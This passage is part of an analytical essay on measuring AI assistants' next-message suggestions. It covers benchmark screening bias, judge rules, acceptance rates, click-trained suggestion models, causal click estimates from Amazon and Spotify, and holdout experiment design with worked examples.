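Chen and colleagues removed messages that they considered unpredictable. After basic filtering, they had about 148,000 WildChat conversations. A language model read each one, including the final message, and assessed whether the user's main intent and key information could be inferred from the earlier messages. It rejected sudden changes of topic and messages that introduced private information. A stronger model then reviewed the conversations that the first model had kept or marked as uncertain. This left about 21,000 conversations, or 14 percent.

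For longer conversations that failed, the program looked back for the latest predictable message and cut the conversation off there. This added 6,700 cases before a final round of filtering.

The 38 percent intent-match rate therefore applies to messages already screened for predictability. If the model matched none of the messages that the screening rejected, its rate across the 148,000 conversations would be about 5 percent. The real rate is probably higher, because the model would have matched some of the rejected messages, and the screening also removed messages for other reasons, such as being unclear or unsafe.

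Three people checked 400 of the screening decisions and agreed with 92 percent of them. But they also knew what the user had asked next, and a message often seems more predictable once we have read it.

Kikuta's gate also selects easier cases, but a real product could use it because it works before the user writes anything. Chen and colleagues' screening requires the message being predicted, so no product could use it to decide when to show a suggestion. Their screening makes sense for comparing methods on cases where a good method can succeed, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how often a suggestion would be right in use.

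### Natural queries and clicks

Chen and colleagues distinguish their task, next-query prediction, from query suggestion, in which developers train a model on click records to produce suggestions people will click. A next-query predictor should produce what the user would naturally ask next. In the earlier two-message example, it should choose A, the better forecast, while a system trained on clicks would choose B.

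The distinction is about what the model learns to produce, not how a company uses it. The uses Chen and colleagues list for their predictor include suggesting follow-up questions and fetching documents before the user asks for them. A system can fetch documents without the user seeing it, but displayed questions can influence users, so a model retrained on their messages may come to favour B after all.

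### Completing and imitating users

Other offline tests give the model the start of the user's message. *ChaI-TeA* (Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues, 2024) and *Chat-Ghosting* (Mishra, Mandal and colleagues, 2025) simulate a user who types a recorded message and accepts a completion only if it exactly matches the text that comes next. They then calculate how much typing the user saves. In one *Chat-Ghosting* example, the user types three of the nine characters in "who am I?" and accepts the rest, saving two-thirds of the typing.

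Longer completions were much harder to get right. In Goren and colleagues' tests on one set of conversations, models offering one suggestion at a time saved an average of 24 percent of typing when they suggested single words, but only 12 percent when each suggestion had to complete the text.

The simulated user's whole message is fixed in advance, so the simulation assumes that suggestions have no influence on what the user writes. The caption and essay experiments contradict this assumption. Researchers can use the simulation to compare how well models predict recorded text, but not to predict how often real users would accept the models' suggestions.

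In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM on WildChat to write the user's side of a conversation, so that developers can test assistants on realistic simulated users. They evaluated it partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token. On WildChat, the larger UserLM had a perplexity of 5.6, compared with 26.2 for an ordinary assistant model of the same size. UserLM also learns when to end the conversation, so it covers cases where the user doesn't reply, which other tests leave out.

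A model can imitate users realistically and still predict their requests poorly. In EditRecBench, UserLM matched only 3 percent of requests with one guess and 11 percent with five. One likely reason is that Kikuta drew UserLM's five guesses at random from the messages it might write, while the other models listed their most likely guesses first.

Suppose a user has a 50 percent chance of sending one message, a 30 percent chance of sending another and a 20 percent chance of sending a third. A forecaster who always picks the first message is right half the time. A simulator that picks messages at random with those same probabilities is more lifelike, but it is right only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent, of the time.

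### The same guess under different judges

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because their judges apply different rules. Suppose again that the user writes "run the tests, but skip the slow ones" and the model predicts "run the tests". This counts as a miss under EditRecBench's rule, but it could earn a 3 or a 4 on NQP-Bench's scale, which converts to 50 or 75 points.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) also scores guesses from 0 to 100, but a score of 75 there means that the guess covers most of the message with minor gaps, while on NQP-Bench a 75 means that the guess has the same intent in different words. The judge in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) rejects any guess that isn't in the user's own voice, such as "The user will ask to run the tests but skip the slow ones", even if the content is exactly right. This rule makes sense for a message box, where the user needs text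 that is ready to send.

Language-model judges can also misapply their own standards. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that such a judge was unreliable and could give high scores to meaningless predictions. Goren and colleagues tried using one to decide whether a user would accept an inexact completion, but they found the task very difficult and counted only exact matches. The judges in EditRecBench and NQP-Bench agreed well with people, but this shows only that they applied each benchmark's rules as people would.

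### Whose messages the logs contain

A product's current users may also be easier or harder to predict than the people in the logs. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are especially prominent in WildChat. Zhao and colleagues hosted their chatbots on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine learning models, and expect that most of their users were connected with the IT community. Even so, in a sample of conversations they classified, about 62 percent of opening messages were requests for help with writing and only 7 percent were about coding. People chatting about an essay send different messages from programmers directing an agent in a terminal, so neither benchmark directly tests suggestions such as "run the tests".

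*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily conversations in the later part of WildChat and therefore uses only data from before September 2024. All of EditRecBench's test cases come from after that date, between January and July 2025. Kikuta removed duplicated conversations and users whose traffic looked automated, and kept only one case per user. This should remove much of the distortion, but it doesn't make the remaining users typical.

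The users in these logs were also responding to older assistants. When an answer contains an obvious error, a request to fix it is easy to predict, but such requests should become rarer as assistants improve. The logs are also public, so the training data of newer models may include some of the test conversations, which would inflate their scores.

ShareChat has its own bias because people choose which conversations to share. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) expect them to pick conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. If people mostly share conversations that went well, many of the messages they send after a bad answer will be missing.

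### Old suggestions in the logs

The prediction being tested can't have influenced a user whose messages were already recorded, but an earlier prediction might have. If the product displayed suggestions, some of the logged messages may be suggestions that users accepted. A new model similar to the one that made those suggestions would predict these messages easily. Goren and colleagues point out that such logs would give an unfair advantage to systems like the one running when researchers collected them.

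WildChat is probably free of this problem, because Zhao and colleagues describe an interface with a text field and a "Run" button and mention no suggested messages. Their description dates from May 2024, so a later change to the interface could have affected EditRecBench's test cases.

ShareChat almost certainly contains some accepted suggestions, because one of its five sources is Perplexity, a search engine that shows related questions after its answers. Bastian, in *Perplexity bets on brand-sponsored questions to fund its AI search ambitions*, reports that these questions account for 40 percent of Perplexity's queries, citing what its chief business officer told Adweek. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), the same executive says, "Forty percent of questions have a follow-up question." That figure could include questions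 that users typed themselves, so the share from clicks may be much lower.

The effect on the whole benchmark is probably small. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that 11 percent of conversations in the public release of ShareChat come from Perplexity, but most of those Perplexity conversations contain a single question. Yan and colleagues' figures for the full collection imply that only about 7,000 of its 517,000 follow-up messages, or 1.4 percent, come from Perplexity. The share in NQP-Bench could be higher, partly because the benchmark takes only one message from each conversation. Its screening might also favour suggested questions that users accepted, since a question that a program derived from the conversation is likely to count as predictable.

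Chen and colleagues did not filter out accepted suggestions. They couldn't have done so reliably for ShareChat, because the collection records details such as sources, timestamps and view counts, but not whether the user clicked a suggestion or typed the message.

The private logs are harder to assess. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the commercial assistant displayed suggestions or, if it did, whether they removed those that users accepted, and other researchers can't check because the logs are closed. Scores were lower on these logs than on WildChat (44.22 against 50.72 for OnePred with Gemini 3.1 Pro), so there is no obvious sign that accepted suggestions inflated them. This is weak evidence, though, because the users and conversations also differ.

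Removing the accepted suggestions would not fully solve the problem, even with a record of every click. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 messages, 100 are accepted suggestions. A new model matches 225 of the 900 user-written messages and 70 of the 100 accepted suggestions. If the old product had shown no suggestions, the model would have matched 50 of the messages sent in those 100 turns, because many users would have asked for the same thing anyway.

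| Treatment of the 100 accepted suggestions | Matches | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 295 of 1,000 | 29.5% |
| Remove them | 225 of 900 | 25.0% |
| Use what users would have sent with an empty box | 275 of 1,000 | 27.5% |

Keeping the accepted suggestions makes the estimate too high. But users tend to accept suggestions in the turns where their next message was easiest to predict, so removing the accepted suggestions makes the estimate too low.

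## What usage records of deployed suggestion features show

Companies that offer predictions of a user's next message could learn from how their users respond, but they have published very little. Claude Code and Qwen Code seem to have no public acceptance rates, and their documentation describes the features in detail without giving usage figures. OpenAI's beta in Codex is less than two months old, so a public figure for it is unlikely.

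The programs can record the necessary data. Qwen lists a log entry with ten fields for each suggestion and another with seven fields for work started early. It rates both as fully aligned with Claude Code's. Anthropic offers companies a dashboard with acceptance figures for Claude Code, but these cover lines of code and tool use, not suggested messages.

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, apparently experimented with predicting users' prompts and dropped the idea. A reply that seems to come from the company, in the Cursor forum thread *Enable Autocomplete Functionality in Chat and Composer Inputs*, says the predictions weren't "accurate enough at guessing what changes users wanted to make". The reply gives no figure and doesn't explain how the company judged accuracy.

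If a company did publish an acceptance rate, we would need to know whether it was a share of requests or of suggestions shown. In April 2026, the Qwen Code developer tanzhenxin (2026) explained in *fix(cli): disable follow-up suggestions by default* that most people who signed in through Qwen's own service never saw a suggestion. They hadn't set up a fast model for the feature, so the request the program sent after each turn either failed or produced a poor result that the program didn't show. Their acceptance rate per request would have been close to zero, however good the displayed suggestions were. The change turned the feature off by default, although Qwen's later user guide still lists it as on.

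### Acceptance rates for code

Code completion has a longer published record. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which developers rejected about 70 percent of suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Models have improved much since then, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

The 70 percent is a share of displayed suggestions, with no comparison to developers who worked without them, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the accepted code the developers would have written anyway. It also doesn't mean that the program predicts correctly 30 percent of the time. If a program makes four guesses while a developer types one line, and the developer ignores three and accepts the last, the acceptance rate is 25 percent, although the program did eventually predict the line. A next-message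 predictor usually makes only one guess per turn.

Developers also accept code before they have decided to keep it. According to *Reading between the lines* (2024), some accept a suggestion to read it with the editor's colour highlighting. Others accept several single-line suggestions in a row and then judge them together. They do much of the checking and editing afterwards. A suggested message is short enough to read in the grey preview, so users have less reason to accept it just to read it, but they may still accept it as a draft to rewrite.

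Companies use acceptance rates partly because they are easy to collect. An article on LeadDev, a website for software engineering managers, quotes one interviewee as saying that when companies first adopt these tools, "any signal is better than none". Companies also use the rate to compare tools, assuming that developers accept more code from a better one. But a tool can raise its rate by making suggestions only when the next line is obvious.

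### Training a model to win clicks

Some companies train their models directly on users' responses to suggestions. The clearest examples come from conversational search, in which an assistant answers questions and suggests what to ask next. The usual measure of users' responses is the click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the suggestions appeared.

*From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three suggestion features in an assistant run by the Chinese search company Baidu. One shows three questions after each answer. Another offers about eight short ways to revise a piece of writing, such as "more elegant". The third uses the current session to suggest a single query in the search box, which makes it the closest of the three to next-message prediction.

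The researchers trained a small model on 14 days of records to estimate the probability that a user would click a suggestion. Their main language model then wrote several lists of suggestions for the same conversation, and the small model scored them. Next, the researchers trained the main model to favour high-scoring lists over low-scoring ones. They repeated the last two steps until the scores stopped improving much.

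If users can click more than one suggestion in a list, its score is the estimated probability of at least one click:

score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the click probabilities of the n suggestions, and the formula treats the clicks as independent. For example, three suggestions with a 5 percent chance each give a score of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The formula doesn't include what the user would have typed without suggestions. The main model's instructions also call for relevant queries that users are "most likely to click".

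In a seven-day test on live users, the click-trained model had higher click-through rates than the same model before click training. The rates were 63 percent higher for the three questions, 24 percent higher for the writing revisions and 42 percent higher for the single query.

The paper omits the actual click rates because of Baidu's policy, but the small model's estimates give some idea of them. For the single query, its average estimate rose from 6.8 percent before the training to 12.1 percent after it. That would be a gain of 78 percent, compared with 42 percent in the live test. If the first estimate was right, the true rate after training was about 9.7 percent. Min and colleagues explain that the small model had been trained on clicks on the old suggestions and was less accurate on new ones with unusually high click rates.

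Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, used a similar method for ByteDance's assistant Cici. They trained their scoring model on 950,000 pairs of suggestions, one clicked and one ignored by the same user. Users tended to click the first suggestion, so the researchers kept only cases where someone had skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. In a seven-day live test, the final system's click-through rate was 34 percent higher than that of a model given only written instructions.

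When the scoring model compared a clicked suggestion with an ignored one, it picked the clicked one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 59 percent on suggestions written by a newer model. Any change to the suggestions can therefore make records of past clicks a worse guide to which suggestions users will click.

Percentage gains can also make small changes look large. *InitGen* (2026) describes a system that suggests ways to start a conversation with an assistant. The system raised the click-through rate by 69 percent, from 0.95 to 1.61 percent, which is less than one extra click per 100 displays. It also produced more suggestions that passed the product's existing checks, so displays rose from 3.81 to 4.49 million. Together, these increases roughly doubled total clicks.

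Training for clicks had side effects. Baidu's model began to suggest near-duplicates, because queries with high click rates resembled one another. The small model also tended to favour longer queries. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of variety for the feature with three questions. Training on estimated clicks alone raised the click-through rate by 60 percent but reduced a diversity score from 85.6 to 65.7. Rewarding variety as well brought the score back to 86.0 and increased the gain in clicks to 70 percent. In Yin and colleagues' system, removing a penalty for unusual text led the model to write badly formatted suggestions that still earned high scores.

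### Why more clicks may not mean better foresight

In all these live tests, both groups of users saw suggestions. The tests give good evidence that users click the new suggestions more than the old ones, but they don't show what users would have asked if they had seen no suggestions.

Suppose the old model's suggested queries get 70 clicks per 1,000 displays and the new model's get 100. The new model may have correctly guessed 30 more queries that users were about to type, interested 30 more users in questions they hadn't thought of, or guessed the same queries as before but phrased them so clearly that 30 more users clicked instead of typing. A company would see the same 43 percent gain in each case. A less accurate forecast can also get more clicks if it persuades enough people, as in the earlier example of messages A and B.

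Some of Baidu's gain may well come from predicting users' next queries more accurately. Min and colleagues gave their model examples of queries that earlier users had typed themselves after asking the same or a similar question. When they removed these examples, estimated clicks fell noticeably. Examples of what people ask unprompted therefore seem to help a model write suggestions that users will click, though this result doesn't show how many of the extra clicks replaced typing.

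The systems' developers wanted suggestions to do more than predict the user's next message. Yin and colleagues want them to "actively lead the conversation" to a successful outcome. They also note that a click often means a suggestion was good enough, not necessarily the best possible, which is one reason they didn't simply train their model to imitate clicked suggestions.

They also had a language model and then six human experts count the useful suggestions in lists of up to three, written for 100 conversations. The final system's lists contained on average 0.8 more useful suggestions than lists from the model that had only written instructions. This is evidence that the system did more than learn to write clickbait. But a useful suggestion may be one the user would never have thought of, so the higher count doesn't show that the system predicted users' next questions better.

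*Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses an offline measure somewhat closer to forecasting, the number of intents in a separately annotated set that a list of suggestions covers. But the main measure in its one-week test on live users is again the click-through rate.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Online shops have a similar problem. Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click a recommended hat that they might have searched for anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) call the click a convenience click if the shopper would have found the hat without the recommendation, and a causal click if not. A convenience click is like a displayed prediction that would have matched the user's next message even if the program had hidden it.

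One study used browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them, covering 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages between September 2013 and May 2014. About 30 percent of the visits came from clicks on recommendations, but the records included no data from a version of Amazon without recommendations for comparison.

To get around this, Sharma and colleagues looked for surges in visits to a single product. If many more people visit the page for a pair of gloves while interest in the hat recommended there stays the same, the extra clicks on the hat are probably due to the recommendation. They judged interest in the hat by its direct visits, which come from searches and ordinary browsing.

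The check on direct visits matters because the event behind a surge can increase interest in both products. For example, when the author George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, many people visited the book's page on Amazon. Some may also have become curious about his earlier books, which Amazon recommended there, and might have searched for them even without the recommendations.

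The researchers counted a surge only if a product's visits in one day were at least five times its median, five times the previous day's figure and five times the average for the previous week. Direct visits to each recommended product could also vary over the week by no more than 30 percent of the size of the surge. About 4,300 surges met these conditions.

In an invented example, a page normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on recommendations. During a surge, it gets 1,100 visits and 42 clicks.

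1. The surge adds 1,000 visits and 30 clicks, so the causal click rate is 30/1,000, or 3 percent.
2. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce 3 causal clicks.
3. The page normally gets 12 clicks, so at most 3/12, or 25 percent, are causal. The other 9 are convenience clicks.

The real estimates were also about 3 percent for the causal click rate and 25 percent for the causal share. So for at least 75 percent of the clicks on these recommendations, shoppers would probably have made the same visit some other way.

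The 25 percent is an upper limit because the second step treats all the usual visitors as people who wouldn't have looked for the recommended product themselves. The method also considers one product page at a time. If Amazon removed every recommendation from its site, shoppers would probably get used to searching more and would find some of the products that way.

An experiment on another site gives the estimate some support. If a quarter of Amazon's recommendation clicks are causal, recommendations account for about 8 percent of all page visits. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a study in which a Latin American shopping site randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users. Showing them increased page views per user by 5 to 9 percent.

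The surges weren't typical of Amazon as a whole, though. They involved more popular products and a larger share of ebooks, and their visitors tended to be more interested in that type of product. The requirement for steady direct visits also favoured pages whose recommendations attracted little interest, which probably lowered the estimate. Without this requirement, the causal click rate was about 4 percent instead of 3.

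Applying the 25 percent figure to a message box would be a mistake. A next-message predictor is designed to predict what the user would do anyway, so displaying its predictions might cause a smaller share of the matches. But it offers a single suggestion that the user can accept with one key, which may persuade people more than a row of products. The definition of success is also stricter. A shopper who would have searched for the hat an hour later would still have found it without the recommendation, but a hidden prediction counts as a match only if the user sends that request in the next message.

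The method would be hard to copy because it needs a sudden change in how many people see a suggestion while their interest in it stays the same. Such cases would be rare in a conversation, where the same text determines both what the program suggests and what the user is likely to want.

### Showing fewer suggestions to people who ignore them

A company can also raise its acceptance rate by changing who sees the suggestions. Claude Code does this to some extent when it shows fewer suggestions to people who ignore them. This is a reasonable courtesy, but it also removes many likely rejections from the record.

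Suppose two groups of users each have 1,000 chances to see a suggestion. One group accepts 50 percent of the suggestions it sees and the other accepts 10 percent. The program first shows both groups every suggestion, then cuts the number it shows the second group to 200.

| | Shown at first | Accepted at first | Shown after the change | Accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that accepts 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
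| Group that accepts 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Both groups | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 1,200 | 520 (43%) |

The acceptance rate rises from 30 to 43 percent, although the predictions are no better and users accept 80 fewer of them. Acceptances fall from 30 to 26 percent of all 2,000 chances. Kikuta's gate for predicted edits also raises the success rate by showing fewer suggestions, but it selects conversations where the guesses seem likely to match, whereas Claude Code's rule selects users by their past behaviour.

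People who seldom accept suggestions may still be easy to predict. A fast typist may often want exactly what the box suggests but prefer to type it. Claude Code would then show fewer suggestions to someone whose messages it predicts well, and the acceptance rate would rise because the record would contain fewer correct but unused predictions.

When Claude Code cuts back on suggestions, it displays a notice that may also affect the number of acceptances. According to Anthropic, the notice includes the instruction "use one to bring them back", which gives users who like having suggestions available a reason to accept the next one even if it isn't quite right. This probably adds few acceptances overall, but they would come from the users with the lowest acceptance rates.

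Some users write their next message before a suggestion can appear. Claude Code lets users type and queue messages while the assistant is working. If a message is still waiting when the turn ends, the program sends it automatically, so the user has no chance to accept a suggestion. A user who has planned a bug fix, a test and a commit might queue all three requests. These may be among the easiest messages to predict, but a record of displayed suggestions would leave them out.

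### Matches without acceptance, and acceptance without a match

Acceptance rates can also be too low or too high as a measure of displayed accuracy. The following invented example covers 1,000 displayed predictions.

| What the user does | Turns | Accepted | Intent match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion and sends it unchanged | 220 | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts it and edits the wording | 30 | Yes | Yes |
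| Accepts it and turns it into a different request | 30 | Yes | No |
| Accepts it by accident, deletes it and writes something else | 20 | Yes | No |
| Types the same request without accepting | 110 | No | Yes |
| Sends a different request or nothing | 590 | No | No |

The acceptance rate is 30 percent, but 36 percent of the predictions are intent matches. If 20 of the 110 users who type the request themselves happen to use exactly the predicted words, 24 percent are exact matches. All three figures describe the same 1,000 turns, so a company could report whichever best supported its argument.

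In this example, the acceptance rate is lower than the intent-match rate because many people type the suggested request themselves instead of accepting it. Some of them may have got the idea from the grey text, so even these matches may include requests they wouldn't have made otherwise. If fewer people typed the request and more accepted the suggestion by accident or edited it afterwards, the acceptance rate would be higher than the intent-match rate.

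A company can correct most of these errors if it stores the suggestion and compares it with the message the user sends. The comparison shows when a user sent a matching message without accepting the suggestion, and when a user accepted a suggestion but then replaced it. This depends on the program recording each event correctly. Qwen's list of problems found in review includes one, since fixed, with the data recorded for the Right arrow key.

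Accidental acceptances are harder to detect when one key both accepts a suggestion and sends it, as Enter does in Qwen Code. A stray keypress then produces an acceptance and an exact match between the suggestion and the sent message. The only sign of the mistake may be what the user does next, such as interrupting the assistant or asking it to undo the work.

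## Measuring the forecast and the influence separately

Unlike an ordinary usage log, a holdout can separate how well the program predicts a user's next message from how much showing the prediction influences that message. After each answer, the program makes and stores a prediction before choosing at random whether to show it or leave the message box empty.

Suppose 420 of the experiment's 1,400 hidden predictions match what users send, as do 490 of its 1,400 displayed predictions. Hidden accuracy is 30 percent, which measures the forecast. Displayed accuracy is 35 percent. The 5-point difference is the display effect, which measures the influence. Because the displayed predictions were chosen at random, the two groups of turns should otherwise be alike.

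The program has to make each prediction before randomly choosing whether to show it. If it chose first, it might skip slow or costly predictions that nobody was going to see, and the shown and hidden groups would no longer contain the same kinds of prediction.

Health researchers use a similar design called a micro-randomised trial, which Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. In one such trial, a phone app called HeartSteps repeatedly chose at random between suggesting a walk, suggesting a brief movement and doing nothing. Researchers randomise only when a suggestion would be appropriate, so the app would not suggest a walk to someone who is driving. The results apply only to the moments when they randomised.

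For a message box, the eligible turns are those in which the product would normally make a suggestion. Claude Code shows fewer suggestions to people who ignore them. If an experiment gives suggestions to some users and none to others, this rule removes turns only from the first group, because the second group has no suggestions to ignore. The experimenter has to switch the rule off or still count the turns it removes as eligible.

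Outside researchers could also run a version of this experiment. Claude Code can output its predictions as data when a script runs it, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Interactive mode*. A researcher could build a plain message box around that output, recruit programmers, and hide a random half of the predictions.

### Published holdouts in other products

No company seems to have published a holdout for next-message prediction. The closest published example is from the music service Spotify, which withholds a small random share of its recommendations. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the resulting data, and data from a message box could easily have both.

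Spotify measures streams over different periods depending on whether it shows a recommendation. If a user sees the recommendation, the company counts a stream within minutes or hours. If it withholds the recommendation, it counts a stream within two days, because people take longer to find music on their own. Subtracting one streaming rate from the other therefore doesn't give the effect of the recommendation. The same problem would arise if an AI company gave users one minute to send a displayed prediction but an hour to send a message that matched a hidden one.

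The other problem is a gap of about 30 percent between the recommendations that Spotify's servers send out and those that appear on people's screens. The withheld group includes everything the servers would have sent, while the displayed group includes only what appeared. In a message box, a similar gap would come from users who start typing before the grey text appears. If a company dropped these users from the displayed group only, it would be comparing people who paused with everyone. It can avoid this by waiting until the text is due to appear and randomizing only if the box is still empty, which leaves early typists out of both groups.

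Spotify used its holdout to train a model that estimates how likely a person is to stream an item with a recommendation and without one. The program then showed a recommendation only if the first probability was high and the second was low. In a two-week test on millions of users, this rule cut the number of recommendations by 7.1 percent. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37 percent, which could be chance (95 percent confidence interval −0.86 to +0.21 percent).

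Vlontzos and colleagues infer that the other 93 percent of recommendations led people to content they wouldn't otherwise have found. This doesn't follow, because the researchers chose the cut-offs partly to remove a target number of recommendations. A stricter cut-off might have removed more recommendations with just as little loss.

Other companies randomise by user. *You Don't Know Search* (2022) reports on a code search tool that offered alternative queries to half of its more than 10,000 users for five weeks. Each user stayed in the same group throughout. GitHub Copilot's developers also assign users at random, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). But they compare a new version with the current one, and both groups see suggestions, so the results don't show what programmers would write without suggestions.

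Advertisers use a close equivalent of the hidden prediction. It is called a ghost ad, and it records the ad that someone in the comparison group would have seen. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that such experiments compare total purchases in the two groups, so nobody has to decide which ad caused which sale. Likewise, an experiment on a message box doesn't need to establish whether influence caused any particular press of the Tab key.

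### Randomising turns, sessions or users

The choice of what to randomise determines which effects the experiment can measure.

| What the program randomises | Best for measuring | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn | Matches, wording, time until the next message | Habits carry over into turns with an empty box |
| Each session | Extra messages, order of requests, finished tasks | Habits carry over from earlier sessions |
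| Each user | Habits, long-term use, total cost | Requires many more people |

A user who has come to expect suggestions may wait for one when the box is empty, or may have learned requests from earlier suggestions. Users may also stop noticing the grey text after seeing it many times, which Qian and colleagues call habituation.

Randomising by turn still gives a valid estimate of the effect at that turn, for users with the mix of past suggestions that the experiment creates. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines effects in this way. Its example is a weight-maintenance app that randomly sent or withheld a reminder to record food each morning for 112 days. The method doesn't assume that yesterday's reminder has stopped having an effect. But people who see suggestions in half their turns may respond differently from people who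 see them in every turn, so the estimate may not exactly match the effect in the finished product.

A company could instead give each user a week with suggestions and a week without. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) notes that such crossover designs assume a stable baseline and need a break between conditions to let earlier effects fade. It is unclear how long a habit of waiting for suggestions would take to fade.

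Randomising both by user and by turn would reveal some of the carry-over. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) notes that online companies often keep a long-running group of users who never receive new features. A company could keep 10 percent of its assistant's users in such a group and randomise by turn for the rest.

| Users | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
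| Never see suggestions | Hidden | 28% |
| See suggestions in some turns | Hidden | 31% |
| See suggestions in some turns | Displayed | 38% |

Showing a prediction has an immediate effect of 7 points. The 3-point difference between the two hidden groups comes from earlier suggestions. Those suggestions may have given users new habits or led conversations to points where the next message is easier to predict. An experiment that randomised only by turn would wrongly count these 3 points as foresight.

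### How many turns the experiment needs

Suppose hidden accuracy is 30 percent and displayed accuracy is 35 percent. Researchers usually want 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. This means an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of turns needed in each group is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

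Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275)/0.0025, or 1,372. A slightly more accurate formula gives 1,377, so about 1,380 turns per group are enough.

This assumes that the turns are independent, but turns from the same user tend to be alike. Some people mostly write "continue", while others write long, varied instructions. If the company randomises by user, it has to multiply the number of turns by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per user and ρ is the correlation between turns from the same user. With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the experiment needs about 4,000 turns per group, or 200 users.

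Randomising by turn reduces the number of turns needed. If each user contributes ten hidden and ten displayed predictions, that user's general predictability affects both groups equally and cancels out. If the display effect is also about the same for everyone, the factor is 1 − ρ, or 0.9, and about 1,240 turns per group would be enough. That would take about 125 users in total instead of 400.

Smaller effects need much larger experiments. Detecting a rise from 30 to 32 percent takes about 8,400 independent turns per group.

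A company that doesn't want to hide half its predictions can hide fewer and run the experiment for longer. If it hides one in ten, it needs about 740 hidden and 6,640 displayed predictions to detect the 5-point difference. This takes fewer hidden predictions than an even split, but more than twice as many turns overall.

A company that wants to show its suggestions have almost no influence needs a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any effect that would matter. As *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* points out, failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish that two versions are equivalent. With 100 turns in each group, even an effect of 10 points would often go undetected.

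### Scoring the forecast

Researchers can score the forecast only on turns where the prediction was hidden from the user. The person or language model that judges whether the predicted and actual messages have the same intent shouldn't know whether the user saw the prediction, since knowing could affect borderline decisions.

Even an impartial judge makes mistakes, and these usually make the display effect look smaller. Suppose the judge rejects 6 percent of correct predictions and accepts 6 percent of incorrect ones. True accuracies of 30 and 35 percent then appear as 32.4 and 36.8 percent, so the measured effect is 4.4 points instead of 5.

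Hidden accuracy also needs a baseline. If users send "continue" after 20 percent of answers, a program that always predicts "continue" is right 20 percent of the time without reading the conversation. The baseline should be strong. In Kikuta's benchmark, five generic edit requests written by hand matched 11 percent of cases, while the popular stock requests matched 17 percent. For a product with regular users, each person's most frequent message would be an even stronger baseline.

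A program may also estimate how likely its prediction is to be right, as Kikuta's gate does. Kikuta suggests showing a list of suggestions if this estimate is at least 30 percent. About one list in five would then appear, and about half of those would contain a match. To check whether the estimates are calibrated, researchers can collect the hidden turns with an estimate near 30 percent and see whether about 30 percent of them match.

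A program that learns only from displayed predictions will tend to overestimate how often users would write the same thing unprompted. Spotify avoids this by separately estimating the probability with and without the recommendation. Vlontzos and colleagues compared both estimates with what listeners did and found them well calibrated, apart from small deviations at high probabilities when Spotify had withheld the recommendation.

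A proper scoring rule rewards a program for telling easy turns from hard ones, which calibration doesn't. A forecaster gets the best expected score under such a rule by stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability, y is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p.

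Suppose half of all turns are easy, with a 60 percent chance of a match, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Three programs predict the same messages, so each has a hidden accuracy of 35 percent, but they state different probabilities.

| Stated for easy turns | Stated for hard turns | Calibrated | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35% | Yes | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 10% | Yes | 0.1650 |
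| 90% | 10% | No | 0.2100 |

The program in the second row is the best forecaster because it gives higher probabilities on easy turns without being overconfident about them. The overconfident program still scores better than the one that always gives 35 percent.

This score has a loophole if programs choose which user message to predict. A program could pick an unlikely message, such as a request for a poem about cheese, give it a probability of zero, and get a nearly perfect score. Researchers can close the loophole by asking every program for probabilities on the same list of possible requests, or by reporting the match rate next to the score.

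### Scoring the influence

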